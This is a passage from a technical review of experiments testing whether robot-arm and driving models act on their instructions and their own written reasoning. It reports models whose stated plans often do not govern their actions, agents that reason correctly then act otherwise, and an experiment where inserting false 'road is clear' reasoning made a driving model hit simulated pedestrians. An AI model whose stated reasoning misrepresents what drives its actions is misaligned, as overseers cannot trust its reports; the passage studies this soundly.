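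In tests of lifting height, steering made the model output movements that it almost never produces by itself. The researchers asked for a lift of at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. Without steering, fewer than 10 per cent of runs met either limit, even when the researchers generated up to 100 candidate action chunks at a time and picked the best. Steering met the limits far more often. Correcting the commanded height after the model had produced it also worked well, so a designer who wants a low lift may not need the model's concepts at all.

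*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* also learns from the robot's behaviour. It shifts the model's internal activity towards patterns found in successful runs and away from those found in failed ones. Average success rose by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on physical robots. The paper concludes that current VLAs already have the relevant knowledge but can't retrieve it when they act. The gains show that the same network can do better without new training, but some of the improvement may come from information about the task in the examples of success and failure, rather than from knowledge the model already had.

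### What can move the arm and what normally does

If changing a model's internal activity changes how the robot moves, that shows the activity can affect movement, but not that instructions affect movement through it. Similarly, a mechanic can turn a jacked-up car's front wheels by hand even if the steering wheel isn't connected to them.

Suppose researchers find that switching on an internal pattern softens a robot's grip. The table shows three ways the rest of the policy could work, with invented forces in newtons.

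| How the policy works | Plain instruction | "Gently" | Plain instruction, pattern switched on | "Gently", pattern held at its plain level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word acts through the pattern | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The word acts by another route | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The word has no effect | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

A steering experiment provides only the column where the pattern is switched on, and all three policies produce 6 newtons there, so it can't tell them apart. Typing the word distinguishes the last policy from the other two. Testing whether the word acts through the pattern requires the final column, where the robot receives the word but the pattern can't respond to it.

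Steering by value vectors is still better evidence about words than this might suggest. Häon and colleagues labelled their vectors from the vocabulary alone, without looking at any movement, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence that the "slow" vectors made the arm's steps smaller. The network probably contains some connection between the word's meaning and the movement, but a typed instruction may never affect the movement through that connection. An easy first check would be to type "slow" and see whether the activations of the "slow" vectors rise.

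The physical tests seem to fit the last row of the table best, though the typed word had a weak effect. Lee and colleagues' speed module, which made π0.5 follow "quickly" and "slowly" without changing the model, also fits that row. Changing the wording raised the share of handle grasps on the mug from 14 to 46 per cent, but it is unknown whether the words had this effect through the direction that the researchers steered.

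Grant and colleagues included the command "Move slowly" among the prompts they gave π0.5. Their probes could tell the types of prompt apart, but they found no significant difference in behaviour between them. The test could easily have missed a robot that did slow down, so this is not direct evidence that the model registers a manner word without using it. The paper's main measures are task success, how often transplanted activity overrides the prompt, and the cosine similarity between actions. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size, so two identical paths at different speeds can get a perfect score.

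### Blocking and removing

Researchers can find out what a policy normally relies on by taking something away. Shi and colleagues blocked attention and found that the words could reach π0.5's actions through the image positions. When they blocked the actions' access to the images, success fell to between 0 and 4 per cent in every group of LIBERO tasks. Hiding only the instruction's own tokens from the action expert lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points, so the larger drop came from losing the images and not just from blocking attention.

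Such a test can't show that the blocked route would be enough by itself, or that the instruction's effect passes through it. Shi and colleagues leave both questions to future work with patching. If blocking the route has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because a backup route may have taken over. The first and second rows of the table would then look the same.

Grant and colleagues may have found such backups. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few recurring features, and looked for features associated with concepts such as "put" and "open". Removing two to five of these features from π0.5 did not significantly affect its success. Strengthening features to 7 times their natural size cut success by 14 per cent, and strengthening them to 15 times cut it by 50.7 per cent. Grant and colleagues suggest that the model stores its motor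 programs redundantly. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the features matter little in normal use and any large enough disturbance does damage.

In earlier tests, removing the features for "put" appeared to cut success on the Goal tasks from 100 to 5 per cent. But those tests disturbed the whole layer, including the path that carries earlier results past it. When the researchers changed only the feed-forward part, the effect disappeared. Without this correction, the paper would have seemed to show that the robot depends on its concept of putting.

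Grant and colleagues also took the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished the robot's goals in the last layer of π0.5's action expert, and replaced their values with those from a different task. In three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time. They take this as evidence that goals and motor programs occupy separate parts of the activity. But if the 20 dimensions controlled the goal at that point, the robot should have switched to the other task. Its failure to switch suggests that a classifier can use these dimensions to identify the goal, but that they don't determine what the arm does.

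### Moving activity from one run to another

Patching combines adding and removing. The experimenter runs the model twice, with different instructions, and copies the activity at one place from the first run into the second. If that activity encodes the difference between the instructions, the second run should start to behave like the first. Because the copied values come from a real run, patching is less likely than a large *α* to push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

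Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and, throughout whole tasks, replaced the activity in its vision-language part with a recording from a successful run. The actions became almost identical to the normal ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 instead of 0.775. Copying just the earliest layer gave 0.997. They conclude that vision dominates the robot's behaviour. However, the successful run had received the correct instruction, so the recording contained the effects of both the words and the images, which the experiment can't separate. It is also hard to judge how much the copied activity helped, because the reported success rates for π0.5 on the Goal tasks with an empty instruction range from 0 to 80 per cent across the paper's tables and versions.

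A second experiment is more informative about language. The researchers gave the robot one instruction while copying in the model's internal activity from a run with another instruction in the same scene. The robot followed the copied activity in 93.3 per cent of cases. Grant and colleagues again credit the visual pathway, but these runs began with the same scene but different instructions, so the internal trace of the other instruction may have at least partly redirected the robot. Vision probably contributed too, because the camera images would have diverged once the arm began to move.

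When the two runs took place in different scenes, the robot completed its own task in only 2.6 per cent of 1,968 pairs. In 99.6 per cent, its path was closer to the one from the recording, and it reached for places where the other scene's objects had been. The recorded activity controlled the arm by directing it to particular locations, with little sign of an abstract concept such as "pick up the bowl" that would adapt to the new scene.

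The effect also depended on which part of the model received the copy. Putting activity from the wrong task into the action expert made the robot reach confidently for the wrong place, while putting it into the vision-language part usually made the robot stall until time ran out. The researchers describe the action expert as encoding how to move and the vision-language part as encoding what to do. "How" means the path of the arm here, and the experiment doesn't show whether a manner word would belong to "how" or "what".

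### Patching one layer at a time

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to find where words affect the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's long tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction ("left" to "right"), naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

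At each layer *ℓ* they copied the activity *a* from the run with the original instruction into the run with the changed one, and measured the effect as

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{original}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{changed}})$$

where *M* is the model's error in predicting the recorded movement. Suppose the error is 0.30 under the changed instruction and falls to 0.12 when the activity at layer 5 comes from the original run. The effect is then −0.18, and layer 5 carries much of what the change in wording did.

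This takes a separate run for every layer, so they first used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from the slope of the error:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \approx (a_\ell^{\text{original}} - a_\ell^{\text{changed}})^{\top}\, \nabla_{a_\ell} M$$

The shortcut's estimates correlated strongly with the exact effects for GR00T N1.7 (0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). With reversed directions in π0.5, the shortcut gave effects of the opposite sign in several layers. The paper explains negative values in two incompatible ways, so the sizes of the effects are safer to use than their signs.

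Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, but only weakly to rephrasing and to instructions naming absent objects. Users would want a weak reaction to rephrasing, but a weak reaction to an absent object is more worrying because it suggests that the robot would carry on with its usual task. The effects of language were largest in the early layers of GR00T N1.7's action expert, and in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5's.

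The strong reaction to directions shows that some words reach the action expert and change its output, but not that the change is correct. The models were not moving a robot, and *M* always compares their output with the original recording. If "the left plate" becomes "the right plate", the error grows when a model's output heads for the right plate, but it also grows when the output becomes incoherent.

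The result may also have less to do with direction words than it seems. Swapping "left" and "right" can name another real destination in the scene, while naming an absent object gave the models no alternative destination. Naming a different object on the table would have helped separate these explanations, but none of the five changes did so. Jiang and colleagues did make that comparison, and found that naming another visible object generally changed the planned action more than naming an absent one.

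## Testing whether a robot's written reasoning decides its action

Some robot models write a short text before each movement. DeepThinkVLA, which controls robot arms, might write that it is about to pick up a bowl, and the driving model Alpamayo might write that it will slow down for a red light. Researchers can test this written reasoning more easily than they can steer a model's internal activity, because they can edit the text by typing and anyone can read the edit. Suppose a robot writes "the egg is fragile, so grip it lightly" and then grips at 6 newtons. An experimenter can change "lightly" to "firmly", keep everything else the same, and measure the force again. Researchers have mostly changed objects, directions and manoeuvres, so "slow down" is the closest they have come to testing a manner word like "lightly".

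### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether written reasoning is functional, meaning that it improves the robot's performance, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action. If a robot breaks fewer eggs when it writes a plan first, the plan is functional, but it is faithful only if its content made the robot grip lightly. Writing the plan might help for another reason, such as giving the network more steps of computation. Reasoning can also be faithful but harmful, as when a robot mistakes an egg for a stone, writes "grip the stone firmly" and crushes the egg because it followed that plan.

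Their formal definition relies on intervention. They divide a driving model's reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "turn right". Suppose an experimenter overwrites one of these steps with a new text *z*. With *a* for the action, *m* for the manoeuvre, and *c* for the observation together with any earlier steps, the reasoning is faithful if, for every step and every *z*,

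$$P\big(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z),\, c\big) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid z)\, P(a \mid m)$$

The *do* means that the experimenter puts *z* there, regardless of what the model would have written. The right side describes a model that continues its reasoning from the new text to a manoeuvre and then acts only on that manoeuvre. When *z* replaces the manoeuvre, *m* is *z*. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a car driven by such a model must turn right, even if the camera shows a straight road.

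Taken literally, this equation is too strict for driving. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply, so the model also needs the image to choose a path, but the right side of the equation omits the image. A more practical test is whether new text moves the action in the direction the text describes, and by more than meaningless text does.

Overwriting is also impractical to optimise directly during training, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker check, called consistency. They check whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Faithful reasoning would pass all five comparisons if the judge were perfect, but unfaithful reasoning can pass them too. For example, a robot that grips everything lightly and always writes "gently" is consistent even if the word has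 no effect on its grip.

### Better driving without better reasoning

To see whether better driving goes with better reasoning, Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. One had learned only from annotated demonstrations, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the image and the reasoning each version wrote, then judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's predicted path was closer to the human driver's.

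The reinforcement-learning version often predicted the better path even when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Its sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its reasoning also improved, so the two were not completely unrelated. But the 200 samples were split into several categories, which left few in each. The comparison also didn't involve changing the text, so it shows only that paths can improve without the reasoning improving, and the text could still have influenced every path.

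The researchers next trained their own driving model to be more consistent. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label examples of consistent and inconsistent reasoning, trained a smaller model called Pinocchio on those labels, and used Pinocchio's scores as part of the driving model's reward. The table shows the results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

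| Training | Path error | Consistent on all five comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding accurate paths alone, adding the consistency reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points and made the path error about 4 per cent larger (the paper reports roughly 5 per cent). Gemini also judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini in particular rates highly. In a check on 100 examples, though, Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators most of the time.

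A second test comes closer to the definition by intervention because it changes the scene and checks whether both the reasoning and the path respond. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasoning responded appropriately in 18.2 per cent of them and its path in 31.8 per cent. Both responded, and were consistent with each other, in 7.6 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to five scenes rather than three. Even if the model's text and path had reacted to hazards independently, both would have reacted in about four scenes, so this result is very weak evidence that the reasoning guided the path.

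### Replacing a robot arm's reasoning

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. DeepThinkVLA writes a new reasoning text before every chunk of ten actions. The researchers replaced this text with another and let the robot carry out the resulting actions in simulation. They ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of replacement.

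Some replacements contained correct reasoning. Others reversed only one kind of claim, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding", or "grasp" to "release". The controls were gibberish and no reasoning at all. The last column shows how often the gripper's command differed from that in the original run.

| Reasoning given to DeepThinkVLA | Success | Gripper commands that differed |
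|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Wrong about what the robot is holding | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong object | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong location | 88% | 24.2% |
| Wrong action | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The robot did no worse with gibberish or no reasoning than with its own reasoning. With only 100 episodes, the true differences could be as large as about 10 percentage points in either direction, so correct reasoning may still help modestly. But the robot also succeeded 91 per cent of the time when its written plan told it to release each object it needed to grasp. A robot that followed that plan should have failed most of the time.

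The text had some effect, as replacing it changed the gripper's commands in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. However, reversing the action in the text changed fewer commands than gibberish did, and none of the replacements measurably changed how close the hand came to the target object. Some of the changed commands may also reflect differences in timing. Slight differences between two runs may lead the gripper to close a few steps earlier in one, which a step-by-step comparison would count as a disagreement.

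In a larger experiment, the researchers corrected the reasoning while the model was writing it. A separate model estimated whether the unfinished text would turn out correct, and made next words more likely if they improved its chances. The share of correct statements about what the robot was holding rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, and that of correct choices of action from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. But over 1,509 episodes on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with changes such as new lighting and distracting objects, the success rate was 78.9 per cent without the correction and 78.3 per cent with it. The correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. Overall success didn't rise even though the robot had room to improve and the corrected statements were about its gripper and next action.

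Yin and colleagues, who built DeepThinkVLA, had reached a more favourable conclusion. They changed the dynamics of the simulation and measured how far the success rate fell. For a version trained only on demonstrations, it fell by 32.0 percentage points, almost the same as the 31.6 for π0-FAST, which writes no reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it fell by 24.4 points with the reasoning and 27.7 with the reasoning masked. They take this 3.3-point difference as a sign that reinforcement learning had made the reasoning matter for the action. But the difference is small, and masking removes the text's form along with its content, so replacing the reasoning with gibberish of the same length would have been a better comparison.

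The robot may have managed without its reasoning because it still had the camera images and the instruction. In most LIBERO tasks, the scene is enough to identify the task, so a written plan adds little. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found partly conflicting evidence in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*: the object names in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning affect its success when only language determines the goal.

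### When a stated intention counts as broken

Karnik and colleagues also compared what DeepThinkVLA wrote with what the robot's fingers did. In the LIBERO-Plus episodes, 81 per cent of the model's texts contained an intention to grasp or release something. For each of these texts, they checked whether the gap between the fingers changed by more than 2 mm during the next ten actions.

| Finger movement after a stated intention | With its own reasoning | With corrected reasoning |
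|---|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| None | 76.1% | about 76% |

The reasoning may matter more than the 9.0 per cent suggests, because the measure undercounts intentions that concern a later step. Suppose the arm needs 50 steps to reach an egg and close its fingers. The model writes "grasp the egg" before each of five chunks, and the fingers close during the last one. The measure would count one intention as followed and four as producing no movement, although the robot did exactly what it wrote. Many of the 76.1 per cent could be cases like this.

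The movements in the opposite direction are harder to dismiss. When the text stated an intention to release, the fingers closed in 23.7 per cent of cases and opened in 8.7 per cent. However, a robot following the text "pick up the egg and release it over the bowl" would need to close its fingers first, and a search for the word "release" could wrongly count that as a contradiction.

A longer time window would create the opposite problem. The fingers eventually close and then open in nearly every task of this kind, so almost every intention would come true if the researchers waited long enough. A fairer test would use the next finger movement, whenever it comes, and treat "release now" and "release over the bowl" as different intentions. An intention about a later step is broken if the robot reaches that step and does something else, or abandons the plan without revising it.

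Replacing the reasoning avoids much of this difficulty, because it compares two runs without anyone having to decide when the robot should carry out an intention. If "grasp" had been controlling the fingers, changing it to "release" should at some point have kept them from closing, and the robot should have failed more often. The replacement experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the finger counts are that DeepThinkVLA doesn't act on its stated intentions.

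### Correcting the reasoning of a car

Correcting the reasoning in the same way had a different effect on Alpamayo 1.5. Karnik and colleagues ran the model in 888 simulated clips reconstructed from real drives, without changing its weights. In one example, the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but Alpamayo wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the model predicted a path in which the car slowed towards a stop.

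In a test on 730 of Alpamayo's texts, correction raised the share that an AI judge rated correct from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. In 300 hard clips among the 888, the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. With correction, the number of statements about braking in these clips rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. Most of that increase came from the larger number of statements, since the loss per statement grew by only about a quarter. The collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent.

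Choosing clips in which the car did badly can make any later run look better, because some of the bad results were due to chance. That may account for part of the improvement in the car's path, but it doesn't explain the fall in collisions well, because a weaker method, which had the model write four texts and picked the best, left collisions in the same clips at 15.3 per cent. Across all 888 clips, corrected reasoning lowered collisions only from 16.2 to 15.3 per cent, which could be chance. The percentages imply that collisions fell from 46 to 32 in the hard clips and rose from 98 to 104 in the others. So corrected reasoning changed how the car drove, but the safety benefit appeared only in the hard clips.

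### Inserting false reasoning into driving models

These results don't show whether the content of the text affected the car or just its presence. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLADriveBench* by inserting false reasoning into three driving models on roads with no obstacles. As a control, they removed each model's own text and reinserted it, which changed nothing, so the insertion itself had no effect.

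At first, ORION seemed to have the most trustworthy reasoning of the models. The researchers compared the manoeuvre in each model's text with what the car did, and ORION's matched 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse in some situations, matching only 13 per cent of the time at medium range when approaching a stopped car. This was partly because Alpamayo slowed down early, and its text still called for slowing down when its own car was barely moving.

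When the researchers replaced the reasoning, the ranking reversed. The table shows how far forward each model then planned to move, compared with its plan under its own reasoning. The distances cover the next 3 seconds for ORION and the next 2 seconds for Alpamayo.

| Model | Text put in place of its own | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Text it had once written before braking | −0.44 m |
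| ORION | The same words in random order | −0.43 m |
| ORION | The word "depicts", over and over | −0.85 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A pedestrian is in the way | −0.35 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A car is in the way | −0.39 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Accelerate | +0.08 m |

ORION's text affected its plan, but apparently not through its meaning. Shuffling the words made no difference, and repeating a single word had almost twice the effect. In another test, the researchers wrote several braking texts and one acceleration text for ORION, and only the acceleration text made it brake more than usual. Its text and its driving had matched so well because both depended on the same camera images, and an observer who only compared the two would have trusted the wrong model.

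Alpamayo 1.5 slowed for texts about obstacles and sped up for a text about accelerating. A general disturbance would be unlikely to cause both changes, so this is good evidence that the content of the texts mattered. The small changes also added up, and after 5.9 seconds of driving with the false report of a car, Alpamayo had covered 20.1 metres less than usual.

The researchers also put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting text that said the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four out of four attempts and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, so the images could override the text when the obstacle was large and obvious. With its own reasoning, Alpamayo had stopped every time.

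Each condition had only four attempts, and the simulator, CARLA, probably exaggerates how much the text affects Alpamayo's actions. Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may therefore interpret CARLA's images less well and rely more on words. They expect the effects on real images to be smaller but in the same direction. ORION was trained on data generated in CARLA, so this problem doesn't affect its results.

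On more realistic images, Alpamayo's reasoning can influence the car without fully controlling it. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of texts and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a third of the texts unreliable, mostly because the model had described something that wasn't there, such as a car in the wrong lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the path the model then produced. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch was a useful warning sign.

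### Why the car and the arm might differ

The difference between Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA more likely comes from what their training rewarded than from access to the reasoning text, which the action-producing part of both models can read. DeepThinkVLA's rewards covered only task success and format, so a policy that ignored its own text and completed the task from the images would have received just as much reward. Alpamayo 1.5's developers, by contrast, used reinforcement learning specifically to make its reasoning and actions agree.

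Results from the older Alpamayo R1 support this explanation somewhat. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, false reasoning changed its plans in the same directions as Alpamayo 1.5's, but three to five times more weakly. They attribute the difference to Alpamayo 1.5's extra reinforcement learning. However, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. To isolate it, someone could train two copies of DeepThinkVLA, reward only one for acting on its text, and repeat the replacements.

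The two jobs also differ in how easily words turn into actions. Alpamayo outputs acceleration, so the car can act on "slow down" at once. "Grasp the egg" requires the robot to reach the right place first, and the images are a better guide to that place than the sentence. DeepThinkVLA may therefore need its reasoning least for the movements that Karnik and colleagues measured. If the robot could output a target force, "grip lightly" might be closer to "slow down", because it could correspond directly to a number.

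Replacing the text could also show why Tactile-VLA pressed harder on a blackboard after writing that it needed more force. If it still pressed harder when that text was replaced with gibberish, or with a statement that it needed less force, the touch readings were probably responsible.

The result for Alpamayo 1.5 may not hold for later models either. Alpamayo 2 barely responded to the instructions in *ReactBench-AD*. An outside instruction is not the same as a model's own reasoning, but its weak response is a reason to repeat the replacement tests on each new version.

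### Reasoning after the action

A model can also write its reasoning after choosing the action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, compared the two orders. With *v* for the image, *p* for the prompt, *r* for the reasoning and *d* for the decision, a model that thinks first follows

$$p(r, d \mid v, p) = p(r \mid v, p)\; p(d \mid r, v, p)$$

and a model that explains afterwards follows

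$$p(d, r \mid v, p) = p(d \mid v, p)\; p(r \mid d, v, p)$$

In the second order, *r* comes too late to affect *d*. The text is an explanation after the fact, so it cannot be faithful in the sense of having produced the action.

They first tested a driving model that writes out its reasoning before acting. In one task, it had to use signs and arrows to choose a direction in a car park, such as "turn right". Replacing its reasoning with a fixed text that always concluded "turn right" cut its F1 score from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. F1 combines the share of the model's decisions that are correct with the share of the correct decisions that it finds. In a second task, the model had to plot a path to a target as a series of points. Replacing its reasoning with a fixed false text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

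The same kind of intervention made the reasoning seem to matter a lot in one task and little in the other. The car-park decision was a short phrase that usually appeared at the end of the reasoning, so the model could copy it. The researchers tried to rule this out by keeping the model's own description of the scene and reversing only words such as "left" and "right". The score again fell sharply, to 16.8 per cent. But a model that was copying would copy those same words, so the test can't separate copying from reasoning. The text did not contain the path, so the model could not copy it, and the text influenced the path far less. A robot that wrote "gently" and then had to produce a grip force would be doing something more like the path task.

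The next table compares the two orders and a model trained without reasoning.

| Training | Car-park score | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49% | 1.82 m |
| Reasoning before the decision | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Reasoning after the decision | 74.50% | 1.80 m |

The models that put the reasoning last did slightly better. Either the training or the order in use could explain this, since the models differ in both. The researchers therefore also trained one model on an equal mixture of the two orders. In the car park, it scored 71.71 per cent when it reasoned first and 74.04 per cent when it decided first, so the order in use seems to matter even when the training is the same.

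Reasoning first sometimes helped. A version of the model with less training in driving improved from 63.73 to 68.89 per cent in the car park when it could reason before deciding. When the researchers gave the fully trained model shorter, more relevant reasoning to learn from, its path error fell to 1.74 metres, lower than the 1.80 metres for reasoning after the decision. So some of the harm from reasoning first probably came from poor reasoning.

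Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with OpenVLA on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The model succeeded in 62.0 per cent of attempts without reasoning, 67.1 per cent when it wrote its reasoning before the action and 69.2 per cent when it wrote it afterwards. The 2.1-point gap between the two orders could be chance, because each of those two figures comes from about 900 attempts. Reasoning written after the action could not have influenced the movement, so any benefit over no reasoning must have come from learning to write it. But the 62.0 per cent comes from an earlier study by other researchers, and differences in training could account for some of the gain.

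Writing the decision before the reasoning also saves time. The driving model's reasoning averaged 130 tokens and its car-park decision took three, so the decision was ready about 44 times sooner that way.

### Reasoning only during training

If the benefit of written reasoning comes from training, a robot may not need to write anything while it works. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes ERVLA, a model that acts without writing out its reasoning first. Its developers added written reasoning to nearly 979,000 robot recordings. During training they randomly included or left out the reasoning, with a signal telling the model which to expect. ERVLA succeeded in 86.9 per cent of attempts on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, compared with 70.8 per cent for the same design trained without written reasoning.

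They also tested which kinds of text help, using a simpler model that writes its reasoning before acting. Without reasoning, the model succeeded in 19.0 per cent of attempts on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that test understanding of instructions. Adding only the goal, the plan or the current subtask lowered this rate slightly. Descriptions of how the hand should move raised it by 4.1 percentage points, and marking the hand's future path in the image raised it by 4.8. All the kinds of text together raised it by 8.2. The goal, plan and subtask helped mainly when combined with text about how to move.

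That is encouraging for manner words, which also describe how to move, although these movement labels cover directions and paths and not force.

The simpler model, which writes text before each action, succeeded less often in every group of tasks when its developers expanded its training from one dataset to four. They blame errors in the automatically generated labels, which can mislead the model because its actions depend on the text before them. ERVLA improved with more reasoning data. This may be because it leaves out the text, but it also produces actions differently from the simpler model.

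In Foutter and colleagues' terms, ERVLA's reasoning is useful without being faithful, because no text exists when the robot chooses its action. A person watching the robot therefore has no plan to read or correct. The words in the training data may still have shaped the network's internal concepts, and those concepts may guide the arm. Only probing and steering the network's internal activity could show whether they do.

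### Choosing the action that fits the plan

A robot can be made to follow its plan even if its network connects words and movements poorly. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of π0 that writes a plan, such as "pick up the soup", and then generates movements. On familiar tasks, most failures came from the movements, and in one test the plans were right every time. The robot might write "pick up the soup" and then grasp the cream cheese.

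The method generates ten different sequences of movements for the same plan, without changing the network. It runs each one in a copy of the simulator and shows GPT-4o the plan, the starting image and the predicted final image. The robot then carries out the first sequence whose result GPT-4o accepts as fitting the plan.

Success on familiar tasks rose to between 94 and 97 per cent. On new combinations of familiar tasks, the method beat the alternatives by up to 15 percentage points. Its lead was largest when the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint. In those tests it succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts, over 17 points more than the next best method.

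With this arrangement, changing the written plan would change which movements GPT-4o accepts, so the whole system can pass an intervention test that the network alone might fail. As with a hand-written rule for "gently", the designers build the link between words and movement outside the network, but a vision-language model can check a much wider range of plans than a fixed rule can.

The experiments ran in simulation, where a copy of the simulator predicts the result of each movement almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could use a learned model of its surroundings instead, though that model would make more mistakes. GPT-4o also receives only the start and predicted end of each movement, so it couldn't distinguish a soft grip from a hard one that left the egg whole. To enforce "gently", the checker would need the predicted contact forces, and at least one of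 the ten candidate movements would have to be gentle.

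## Language-model agents that say one thing and do another

If a robot writes "grip it lightly" and then squeezes hard, the reason may be that its gripper can only open and close, or that its training recordings left out force. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as editing a file or pressing a virtual button. Its actions are text, and the same network produces them in the same way as its reasoning. If it writes that the yellow button is the best choice and then presses the red one, missing force sensors and poor motor skill can't be the reason, because it only had to write "yellow" again.

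### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested this with a bandit task in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). The model is in an imaginary room with coloured buttons, and each button gives random rewards that vary around its own average. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

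A standard rule for this, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In its textbook form, the score of button *a* is

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where *r̄<sub>a</sub>* is the button's average reward so far, *t* the number of presses, and *n<sub>a</sub>* how often the model has pressed this one. The second term is a bonus for buttons it knows little about. In one example from the paper, the model has pressed green twice and blue, orange and red once each. Red paid best, with 0.5, and its score is 0.5 + 1.79 = 2.29. But the model has never pressed yellow, so yellow's bonus is unlimited and the rule says to press it next.

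The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. Over 64 games, 87 per cent of the reasoning texts were correct. After correct reasoning, the model pressed the right button 21 per cent of the time and the "greedy" one, the best of those it had already tried, 58 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64 per cent.)

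By these definitions, the greedy button can differ from the right one only when the right one is still untried, so the gap is mostly a failure to try new buttons. The gap may also look larger than it is, because a model that never presses yellow can repeat the same correct calculation and the same mistake at every remaining step. When the researchers had the agent try every button once at the start, the 27B model performed nearly as well as the UCB rule.

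Written reasoning still had some effect. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried 65 per cent of them when it wrote its reasoning and about 25 per cent when it didn't. The text was functional, in the sense used for robots' written reasoning, but its conclusion often didn't determine the model's action.

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy repeated actions. When one button appeared many times in its history, it chose that button 96 per cent of the time, even if the button gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training on text, where whatever has just appeared often appears again.

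They then trained the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. A model wrote its reasoning and an action, received the button's reward, and lost 5 points if it named no valid action. The reward did not depend on whether the action agreed with the reasoning. After training, both models came closer to the reward from the best possible play, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. When its history contained at most ten repetitions, that model chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70. Giving an extra point for each button tried for the first time raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

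The paper concludes that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But the 87 and 21 per cent figures come from the largest model and the improvements from the two smaller ones, so these results don't show how much of the gap the training closed. The smaller models could have improved by reasoning better, by acting on their reasoning more often, or both.

### Stated values and chosen actions

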